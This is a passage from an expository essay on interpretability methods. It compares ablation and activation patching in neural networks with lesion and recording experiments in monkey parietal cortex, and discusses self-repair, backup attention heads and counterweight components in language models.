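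The same reasoning gives a less clear answer for LIP. The monkeys' bias faded during a session and often came back, in weaker form, at the start of the next. This would roughly fit if the areas that receive signals from LIP adjusted to an imbalance between the hemispheres, then partly readjusted while LIP was working again. But the bias could also have faded because those areas learned to use information from elsewhere, as Jeurissen and colleagues favour. The monkeys still neglected one side in the fruit test, which is evidence against a general readjustment of the whole hemisphere, but a change limited to the circuits for the trained task would fit both results. Jeurissen and colleagues never switched to silencing LIP for a few seconds at a time, so their experiment has no equivalent of the third stage in the mice.

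### Signals that a decision may not use

It may seem strange that MT, which mattered more to the monkeys' performance, predicted their choices less well. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a decision depends on the total firing of $N$ neurons whose random fluctuations are independent and equally large. The correlation between any one neuron and the total is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

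If a decision depends on the total activity of 100 independent, equally variable neurons, each neuron has a correlation of only 0.1 with the total, although together they determine it completely. A neuron that only receives a copy of the total has a correlation of 1 with it but contributes nothing. Real neurons share fluctuations, which can make a neuron predict the choice whether or not it contributes. Choice probability, which measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the choice, is therefore poor evidence of whether an area helps to make a decision.

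Signals can also travel back from the areas that make a decision to the areas that supplied the evidence. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that these top-down signals may produce a correlation that researchers mistake for a contribution to the decision. They would then have cause and effect reversed, and recording from more neurons of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. Huk and Meister (2012) argue in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* that even if an area does contribute, activity that resembles a psychological process doesn't show which computation the neurons perform.

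Recording and inactivation can be more useful together than alone. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, researchers recorded slow voltage changes in visual area MT in two monkeys and visual area V4 in two others. They calculated how well these voltages predicted the monkeys' choices before and after silencing nearby neurons. If a signal still predicts the choice after the local neurons stop firing, their firing can't be producing it, and input from elsewhere becomes a more likely source.

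## What do ablation and activation patching each measure in a neural network?

Katz and colleagues could silence neurons in LIP, but they could not make them fire as they would have for a different display. Researchers can do the equivalent in artificial neural networks, because they can set any activation to any value. The value they choose can determine whether a component looks essential or irrelevant.

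### Components as mediators

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable, the mediator. Mueller and colleagues use it as a common framework for experiments on language models. The change to the input is the cause, the component is the mediator, and some measure of the output is the effect.

For example, a model that has read "The key" should give "is" a higher probability than "are", and the reverse after "The keys". The total effect of changing "key" to "keys" is the change in the gap between the two probabilities. A neuron's indirect effect is the change in that gap when the model reads "The key" but the neuron is set to the value it has for "The keys".

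The researcher can do the same calculation after inserting zero, but the result then includes everything the neuron contributed, whether or not it related to singular and plural. Mueller and colleagues point out that ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" could make "is" less likely relative to "are", even though the neuron plays no general role in grammar. They describe constant values such as zero as having high recall and low precision, meaning that these values pick out most of the relevant components, along with others that matter for unrelated reasons. Values from a matched input are more precise, but they miss any component that the change of input doesn't affect.

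### Which value to insert

The table lists the common interventions, starting with those that take a component furthest from its normal values. In patching experiments, the "clean" input produces the behaviour under study and the "corrupted" input is a similar one that doesn't.

| Intervention | Value inserted | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight deletion | Zero, on every input from then on | What can the network do without the component? |
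| Zero ablation | Zero, on the chosen input | Does the output depend on anything the component contributes? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of inputs | Does the output depend on how the component varies across those inputs? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the network do if the component carries no information about the input? |
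| Resample ablation | The component's value on a random other input | Does the output change if the component carries information about the wrong input? |
| Patching, corrupted into clean ("noising") | The component's value on the corrupted input | Is the component's clean value necessary for the behaviour? |
| Patching, clean into corrupted ("denoising") | The component's value on the clean input | Is that value enough to restore the behaviour? |

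Zero has no special meaning for most activations. A neuron in a worm is often silent, but an artificial neuron may never output zero in normal use.

Deleting the weights that carry a component's output has the same effect as setting that output to zero at every position in the input. Researchers can instead replace the weights with an average. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that using the average of all the weights in the same matrix gave nearly the same results as setting them to zero, because that average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Using averages of single rows or columns disturbed the model by a similar amount overall but had less consistent effects on the text it produced.

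Zero ablation removes an attention head's entire output, while mean ablation keeps the output's average and removes only the variation around it. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which tests attention heads in reasoning models, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The researchers therefore used zero ablation and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

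The average activation may be a value that no input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as one argument for taking the replacement value from another real input, since zero and mean values may both move the network too far from activations that can occur.

### Optimal ablation

Replacing a component's activation with a value that is normal for that component can still give the rest of the network false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the current input that later components would have used. Spoofing adds false information, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one or receives contradictory signals. Resample ablation causes both, because it replaces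 information about the current input with information about another input.

To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that harms performance least. If $M(x)$ is the network's normal output on input $x$, $M(x,v)$ is its output when the component is fixed at $v$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs, the optimal constant is

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x,v),\, M(x)\big)$$

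No method that inserts a value unrelated to the input can have a lower average loss than replacing the component's output with the best constant. Any such method amounts to choosing among constants at random, and the average loss over several constants can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Researchers have to search for this constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average output and adjusts it in up to 1,000 small steps.

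Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. They attribute most of the damage from the three older methods to spoofing.

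These figures also suggest that resample ablation tends to do more damage than mean ablation, even though it inserts a value that the component actually takes. So how unusual a value is for one component doesn't reliably predict how much inserting it will disrupt the network.

Optimal ablation cannot detect the role of a component that has the same value on every input in the task, because the best constant is that value and the ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation over the same inputs has the same problem. A component that indicates throughout the task that the answer is a name would therefore seem to play no role, even if the network fails without it. Replacing its value with its average over general text could reveal the role.

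### How patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a question about how a model recalls facts:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
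4. Measure how far the logits have shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

The prompts determine what the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them won't pick out components that identify the language or the kind of question. To find the components that handle language, a researcher could patch in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro". Ablation can't separate these roles, because it removes everything a component contributes.

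Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Suppose a behaviour occurs only if two components, P and Q, both have their clean values. Corrupting either one stops the behaviour, so noising detects both. Restoring only one in the corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising detects neither. If a clean value in either P or Q is enough, the components are redundant, and denoising detects both while noising detects neither.

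Denoising can also attribute one component's effect to another. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean value alone brings back "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's output. Noising shows that the behaviour needs both the head and the neuron.

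Patching comes close to Craver and colleagues' matched interlevel experiments. Saving activations is a form of recording, denoising resembles stimulating a component without its usual input, and noising resembles inhibiting it while the input is present. The researcher inserts a recorded value, so the matching condition holds automatically. But the rest of the network is still processing the other input, and that combination of states may never occur in normal operation.

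### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a single-author preprint, gives an exact account of how patching and ablation differ in a simplified network. The network adds up its components' contributions and decides between two options according to whether the total is positive or negative. On input $x$ the total is

$$s(x) = c + \sum_i b_i\,a_i(x)$$

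where $a_i(x)$ is the activity of component $i$, $b_i$ is the weight that the output gives it, and $c$ is everything else. Suppose the total is positive on input A and negative on input B.

Patching component $i$ from A into B replaces $a_i(B)$ with $a_i(A)$ and leaves every other term alone. When we subtract the original total from the new one, the other terms cancel:

$$\big(c + b_i a_i(A) + \textstyle\sum_{j\neq i} b_j a_j(B)\big) - \big(c + b_i a_i(B) + \sum_{j\neq i} b_j a_j(B)\big) = b_i\,\big(a_i(A) - a_i(B)\big)$$

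Ablating component $i$ on B removes its term, so the change is

$$\big(c + \textstyle\sum_{j\neq i} b_j a_j(B)\big) - \big(c + b_i a_i(B) + \sum_{j\neq i} b_j a_j(B)\big) = -\,b_i\,a_i(B)$$

Activation patching measures how much a component's activity differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how far its activity on one input is from zero. The activity can be close to zero on that input but very different on the other, or far from zero on both but nearly the same.

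Take two components with weights of 1 and a constant of 0.2. Both have a value of 2 on input A and −0.5 on input B.

| Run | First component | Second component | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 2 | 4.2 | A |
| Input B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | B |
| Input B, first component patched from A | 2 | −0.5 | 1.7 | A |
| Input B, first component ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | B |
| Input B, both components ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | A |

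Patching either component into B reverses the decision, but ablating either one alone doesn't. Both results are correct, but a researcher who only patched would conclude that each component controls the decision, while one who only ablated single components would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both shows that the components are redundant on input B, since either can keep the total negative alone. Khemais proves that such cases exist for any number of components, two or more.

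A third component, also with a weight of 1, has an activation of 3.2 on A and 3 on B. Ablating it on B shifts the total by 3, six times as much as ablating either of the first two. Patching it shifts the total by only 0.2, compared with 2.5 for each of the others. One would expect this pattern from a standing condition. If the component's activation were the same on both inputs, patching would have no effect.

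The other interventions also change the total by $b_i(v - a_i(B))$, where $v$ is the value inserted on input B. If A and B are equally common, the average for each of the first two components is 0.75, so mean ablation of either one on B raises the total to 0.45 and reverses the decision. If there are nine B inputs for every A input, the average is −0.25, the total becomes −0.55, and the decision stays the same. The choice of dataset can therefore determine whether a component seems to matter under mean ablation.

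Khemais emphasises that patching changes one run of a network, whereas deleting weights changes every run. But he proves that, for a single component on a given input, removing part of its output through the weights has exactly the same effect as removing that part from the activation. The disagreement between patching and ablation in these examples therefore comes from the value inserted, not from whether the researcher edits weights or activations.

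### When contributions don't simply add up

Both formulas depend on three assumptions:

- Each component adds its contribution to a running sum, in a direction that doesn't depend on the input.
- Changing one component leaves everything else in the sum as it was.
- The decision depends on a weighted total of what is in the sum.

Transformers come close to meeting the first assumption, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. The second often fails. In each layer, the block that processes positions separately, known as an MLP, reads a stream that already includes the attention heads' output. Let $r$ be the stream that the MLP reads, $h$ the contribution of one head, and $g(r)$ the MLP's output. Ablating the head removes $h$, but it also changes the MLP's output by

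$$g(r-h) - g(r)$$

The formulas leave out this interaction, which Khemais shows is roughly proportional to $h$ when $h$ is small. The interaction disappears if the researcher ablates only the MLP, since the head has already run by then. His full result covers a single layer that feeds directly into the output.

Interactions also explain why noising and denoising can disagree. In the additive network, patching A into B and patching B into A change the total by the same amount in opposite directions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the difference for networks in general. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the output on input $x$ when the component has the value it takes on input $m$. With a clean input $A$ and a corrupted input $B$, noising measures $Y(A,A) - Y(A,B)$ and denoising measures $Y(B,A) - Y(B,B)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives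 the interaction:

$$Y(A,A) - Y(A,B) - Y(B,A) + Y(B,B)$$

This is zero if changing the component has the same effect whichever input the rest of the network receives. It tends to be larger when the two inputs differ more and when the later layers respond more nonlinearly.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each measure. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.996 for a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For the sentences about Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in a larger version of GPT-2.

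With the unrelated names, putting the clean value of head L9H9 into the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 2.58. Putting its corrupted value into the clean run (noising) lowered that difference by only 0.29. Other heads showed the opposite pattern. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising. The unrelated names include no repetition, so restoring one of these heads provides little information that the rest of the network can use.

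The effects of whole groups don't add up either. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task, the set of components responsible for it. Patching corrupted values into those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added up, patching all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68. The other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is working and lower it when the circuit is corrupted.

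### Khemais's tests on small transformers

Khemais trained small four-layer networks on a task with two formats. Each network saw three pairs of symbols, each a key and its value, then a marker and one more symbol. After marker A, the last symbol was a key, and the network had to give its value. After marker B, the last symbol was a scrambled key, which the network had to unscramble before it could find the value. He left out the normalisation step that language models usually apply before the output, so the third assumption held exactly.

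In one of Khemais's networks, patching only the first layer's MLP from one format into the other flipped the answer in 85% of cases. The patch typically moved the output slightly past where the other input would have put it (median 1.043 times the full distance). When Khemais ablated the weights feeding this MLP, the network still answered 57% of inputs correctly. This fits the prediction that patching and ablation can disagree, but the ablation still had a clear effect, causing 43% of answers to be wrong. The two interventions may also have differed in how much they changed. In his other networks, Khemais removed only the directions in which a component's activity differed most between formats, whereas patching replaces the component's whole output.

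In another network, ablating one attention head made the network wrongly unscramble symbols after marker A in 93% of test cases, while 96.3% of its answers after marker B remained correct. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network answered 99.7% of marker A cases correctly, but in 97.7% of marker B cases it read the symbol as written instead of unscrambling it. So the network can't strictly have needed the head to handle marker A, although the first ablation alone would suggest that it did. Lashley described similar cases, in which a function returned after further damage.

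Khemais also tested how well the additive theory predicts what an ablated network will do. He measured the interaction for 14 sets of ablated components across five networks. The interaction was below 6.78 logits whenever the theory predicted well and above 9.95 whenever it predicted badly, which seemed to give a cutoff for trusting the theory. He then kept the rule unchanged and applied it to all 39 possible sets, 25 of them new. Nine broke the rule, including six of the new ones, and seven fell into the previously empty gap. Khemais withdrew the claim of a clear separation.

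The results still supported a weaker relationship, in which larger interactions went with less accurate predictions. The rank correlation was −0.83 over all 39 sets and −0.85 over the 25 new ones. A second task on a smaller network gave −0.90, although he had to loosen his criterion for choosing components to have enough sets to test. The correlation is partly due to how the measures are defined, because both compare the theory's prediction with the same ablated network. The interaction is the size of the error in the output, and the accuracy is how often the predicted answer was right. The experiments are better evidence that the additive theory fails by varying amounts than that anyone can predict when it will hold.

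### How much does the choice of ablation matter?

In several recent experiments, researchers reached the same conclusion whichever type of ablation they used. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Performance on school maths problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and performance on arithmetic fell by 60.2% and 55.4% respectively. The differences between the two methods are comparable to the variation between random samples of the questions.

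*Beyond Importance* (2026) compares the effects of deleting components in GPT-2 small and swapping in their values from another input. This roughly compares the effect of a component's activation level with the effect of how its activation differs between inputs. For the two groups of components the paper focuses on, swapping had the larger effect, whether deletion replaced their values with zero or with the mean.

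Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to test circuits for six tasks in five models, and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. They compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and makeup, since removing that many components does general harm. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt performance more than ablating the random set. But when the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with one method and 5.4 for those found with another. These ablations support a presence claim about the components, but give little reason to think those components do anything specific to the task. Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific.

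The choice of ablation matters more when researchers test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by keeping it and replacing everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports tests of both necessity and sufficiency on the same components. Replacing the circuit gave a necessity score of 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. One possible reason is that resampled values carry information about other inputs, so hundreds of them together may push the output towards wrong answers, while zeros don't favour any particular answer. If so, the higher figure for zeros isn't evidence that the circuit is more complete.

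The choice between patching components and setting them to zero can also change which methods for finding important components seem to work best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares such methods using both treatments on the components each method leaves out. Several methods that estimate importance from gradients (how quickly the output changes as an activation changes slightly) did well with patching but not nearly as well with zeroing. A gradient describes small changes around a component's current value, and zero may be far from that value.

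## Do neural networks compensate when a component is ablated?

A trained neural network can partly compensate for an ablation even though its weights stay fixed, unlike a damaged brain, which can compensate over hours or weeks because its cells change. Later components in the network use the outputs of earlier ones, so removing one component often changes what the later ones do. When those changes offset part of the damage, researchers call it self-repair. Self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it was. Researchers disagree about whether it happens because normally inactive backup components become active, or because later components were already counteracting the ablated one before it was removed.

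### Early reports of self-repair

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small finds the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy that name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these three heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name did so instead. They called these other heads backup name movers. They also found two "negative" name movers, which push the intact model away from the right name.

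Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's preferred next word. They then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. For most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers also lose an input.

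"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs, which lowered the logit of the preferred word in the intact network, lowered it less after the ablation. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was near the middle of the network.

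McGrath and colleagues used a simple formula to show how different these two processes are. Let $x$ be a component's contribution, which normally equals some input $u$, and let $f$ be the response of a later component. The output is

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

If the later component always erases the earlier one, $f = -x$ and the output is always 0. If the later component is a backup, $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ otherwise, so the output is always $u$. In both cases, setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged.

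Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the model's prediction. Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges every other contribution. By a rough estimate, this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.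 Another part came from small groups of neurons whose output had opposed the head's and weakened when the head was removed, but which neurons did this depended on the text. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a later component responds to an earlier one at a fixed rate, and that this response is already present before any ablation. To test this, they changed an early component's signal in steps instead of only removing it.

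They asked four language models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs that a model judged correctly. They measured the margin, the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, giving one or two "core" neurons the values they had on the partner statement reduced the total margin by 53 to 57%.

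Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on one statement, $a'$ its value on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. If a researcher sets the neuron to $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 sets it to the value it would have for the opposite statement. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement the model is processing.

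Patching the partner's value into a core neuron always gives a dose of −1, but the dose from a zero ablation depends on the pair. If a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. If the two values are 3 and 2.8, zero gives a dose of −29. Replacing the value with an average is close to neutral over many pairs, but can also give a large dose when a pair's two values are close together. Ablating a component on many inputs therefore gives a different dose each time, which might explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

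### A line or a switch?

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network responded. They worked with "directions", each of which is a neuron or another small unit that adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream. To find a direction's contribution $E$, they held the core at some dose and replaced the direction's activity with the value it took on the partner statement, where they had given the core the opposite dose. The contribution is the amount by which this lowers the margin. A positive contribution supports the right answer, and a negative one works against it. They propose that

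$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is what the direction contributes regardless of the core's signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. They call a direction with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

Suppose a counterweight has an "own" of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −3. It contributes −2 in the intact network, +1 when the core is neutral and +4 when the core has its partner's value, which is a dose of −1. Its contribution changes sign even though its response to the core stays the same. At a dose of −1 the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so opposing the core supports the right one. One neuron in the Gemma model went from −2.1 to +3.9 in this way as the researchers lowered the dose.

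A single deletion can't distinguish the invented counterweight from a backup that switches on once the core's signal is gone. The table shows how much each one's contribution rises above its normal level.

| Dose given to the core | Rise in the counterweight's contribution | Rise in the backup's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 (neutral) | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
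| −1 (partner's value) | 6 | 3 |

If an ablation happens to land on the neutral dose, both contributions rise by 3. Only the other doses show the difference.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers then ran the experiment at +0.5 and −0.5, doses they had not used for fitting. The lines predicted these results well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect prediction).

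Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where their intervention could reach ten of the heads. Seven of the ten followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour in these heads is the release of a response already active in the intact network.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found separate evidence that components oppose one another even when nothing is ablated. They measured the direction of each layer's contribution to the residual stream as models read ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including the four that Ahmad and colleagues used, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.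 When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole layers, so individual heads in GPT-2 could still oppose each other.

### How far does the line extend?

The main experiment covers one task and one position in the text, the point where the model gives its verdict. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions in advance, picking ones whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". We therefore can't infer from the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays how common counterweights are in the rest of the network.

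Ahmad and colleagues claim that the response is linear only between doses of +1 and −1. Beyond −1 it levels off, and some zero ablations fall in that region. Even between +1 and −1, a nonzero slope doesn't show that the response is linear. The tests at the half doses are better evidence of linearity, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well.

Averaging could also hide a backup that switches on abruptly. Each point on a line combines results from about 480 to 600 pairs of statements, so if the backup switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly. To rule this out, researchers would have to check how the response changes with dose within individual pairs.

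The researchers also found that the weights partly predict the strength of the response. The more closely a direction's input weights matched the pattern the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). In a network with fixed weights, any response to an ablation is built in, including a switch, so these correlations fit a built-in response without ruling out a switch. The match also predicted a direction's contribution in the intact network about as well as it predicted the slope.

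Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to renormalisation, but it explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The two estimates come from different interventions and measures, so they needn't conflict.

### Are there dormant backups?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the backups in GPT-2 small as dormant components that an ablation activates. When they removed the three name movers, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their usual outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The change in the backups therefore caused some of the compensation.

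To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed. They ranked the heads by how much larger the effect of ablation was with the name movers removed. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network and 50% for chance. They also repeated the test after removing other sets of three heads, whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. The ranking was then no better than chance at identifying the backups, so the backups seem to respond to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general.

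Gong and colleagues also prove that, in an intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. The two can have the same activation, the same effect when ablated alone, and the same influence on the output when changed slightly. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but the backups in GPT-2 small are not perfectly dormant, because together they already contributed 0.57. Their contribution also grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers, which looks more like a gradual response than a switch.

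The two accounts are more similar than their language suggests. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope, so it doesn't have to work against the right answer in the intact network. For example, a head with an "own" of 3 and a $\gamma$ of −1 would contribute 2 normally and 3 when the core is neutral. It would count as a counterweight even though it supports the right answer, and does so more strongly when another component fails. Holding the backups at their usual outputs can't distinguish between the accounts, because preventing a counterweight from relaxing would also reduce the repair. The measured contributions aren't directly comparable either, since Gong and colleagues' 0.57 and 1.68 are direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues measured each unit's total effect on the output.

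The term "backup" may also be too narrow for these heads. Rushing and Nanda found that the heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. The heads also began copying names when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally read. This may be because both kinds of head respond to the same signal that a name is needed, but the name movers usually remove that signal before the backup heads can read it.

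The evidence for repair is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Gong and colleagues tested whether their ranking predicted which heads carried repair after they removed other groups of heads. The ranking was positively related to repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A small ablation effect is not enough to show that repair took place. Khemais constructed redundant networks in which ablation has a small effect even though nothing in them responds to it.

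### The same ablation on familiar and unfamiliar data

Self-repair makes it harder to interpret an ablation that has no effect. If later components usually restore 70% of a loss, ablating a component with a large role will still show an effect, but one with a modest role may seem irrelevant. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited damage to circuit research, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even after partial repair. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

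An ablation can also have little effect on one set of inputs and a large effect on another. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could get every training example right either by checking whether there were as many opening as closing parentheses or by checking whether the parentheses were properly nested. To find out which rule each network had learned, they tested it on unfamiliar strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested.

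They then forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding symbols. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but changed substantially on unfamiliar ones. Networks with one type of head that tracked nesting became worse at applying the nesting rule, while networks with another type became better. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24).

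Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation without an effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. They suggest that redundant circuits may compensate on familiar data and fail on unfamiliar data. But the networks may instead have had an easier way to classify familiar strings before the ablation. Counting was enough to classify every one of them, and a head that attends evenly can still carry information about the proportions of the two symbols.

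In either case, the ablation result applies only to the inputs the researchers tested. A network that can process familiar strings without its nesting heads may still need them to process others.

### Is a backup part of the mechanism?

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for a network's output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the ones that compensate when that component is ablated. The answer affects whether a backup component is constitutively relevant.

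According to Craver and colleagues' 2021 account, a component must lie on a causal path from the phenomenon's input to its output. A counterweight does so in the intact network, because the input changes its activity, which in turn changes the output. It may make the right answer less likely, but Salmon's football example showed that this doesn't exclude it. If the heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested are counterweights, they belong to the normal mechanism, and earlier ablation experiments were wrong only about their role in it.

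A completely dormant backup would not lie on such a path. Silencing it in the intact network would change nothing. Stimulating it might produce the right name, but that would only show what it can do. It would link input to output only once the name movers were gone, so it would be part of the damaged network's mechanism but not the intact network's. Both mechanisms would produce the same phenomenon. The kidneys are a different case, because both are working before a surgeon removes one.

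A backup would count as a component if the phenomenon included coping with damage. Including it is reasonable for animals, since injury and disease are part of their lives, but less convincing for a language model, which never undergoes an ablation in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break parts of a network, making backups useful while it learns, but they had no direct evidence for this. The case for including GPT-2's backups is stronger if the phenomenon is copying names in text generally, and not only in sentences like the one about Mary and John, because these heads already take part in that without any damage.

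Baumgartner and Casini's theory might count even a dormant backup as part of the mechanism. It requires that anything that changes the phenomenon also changes some component in the proposed set. Once the name movers have been ablated, ablating the backup changes the output without changing the name movers, so a set that contains only the name movers seems to fail this requirement. Whether this counts against the set depends on whether an explanation of the intact network must also cover the damaged one.

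## Can tests within the normal range mislead as well?

Activation patching can also give wrong results, though it seems safer than zero ablation because it inserts a value that the component takes on a real input. Most of the evidence comes from neural networks, where researchers can set every activation exactly.

### Patching a direction

Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch a direction instead of whole neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across neurons, written as a vector $v$ of length 1. If a component's activations are $h_A$ on input A and $h_B$ on input B, patching $v$ from A into B gives

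$$h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The patch sets the amount of the pattern $v$ to the amount that input A produces, and changes nothing else. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds useful directions by adjusting $v$ until the patch has the effect the researcher wants on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that the undisturbed network doesn't use. Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three neurons. The first and third take the value $x$ and the second stays at 0. The output is

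$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

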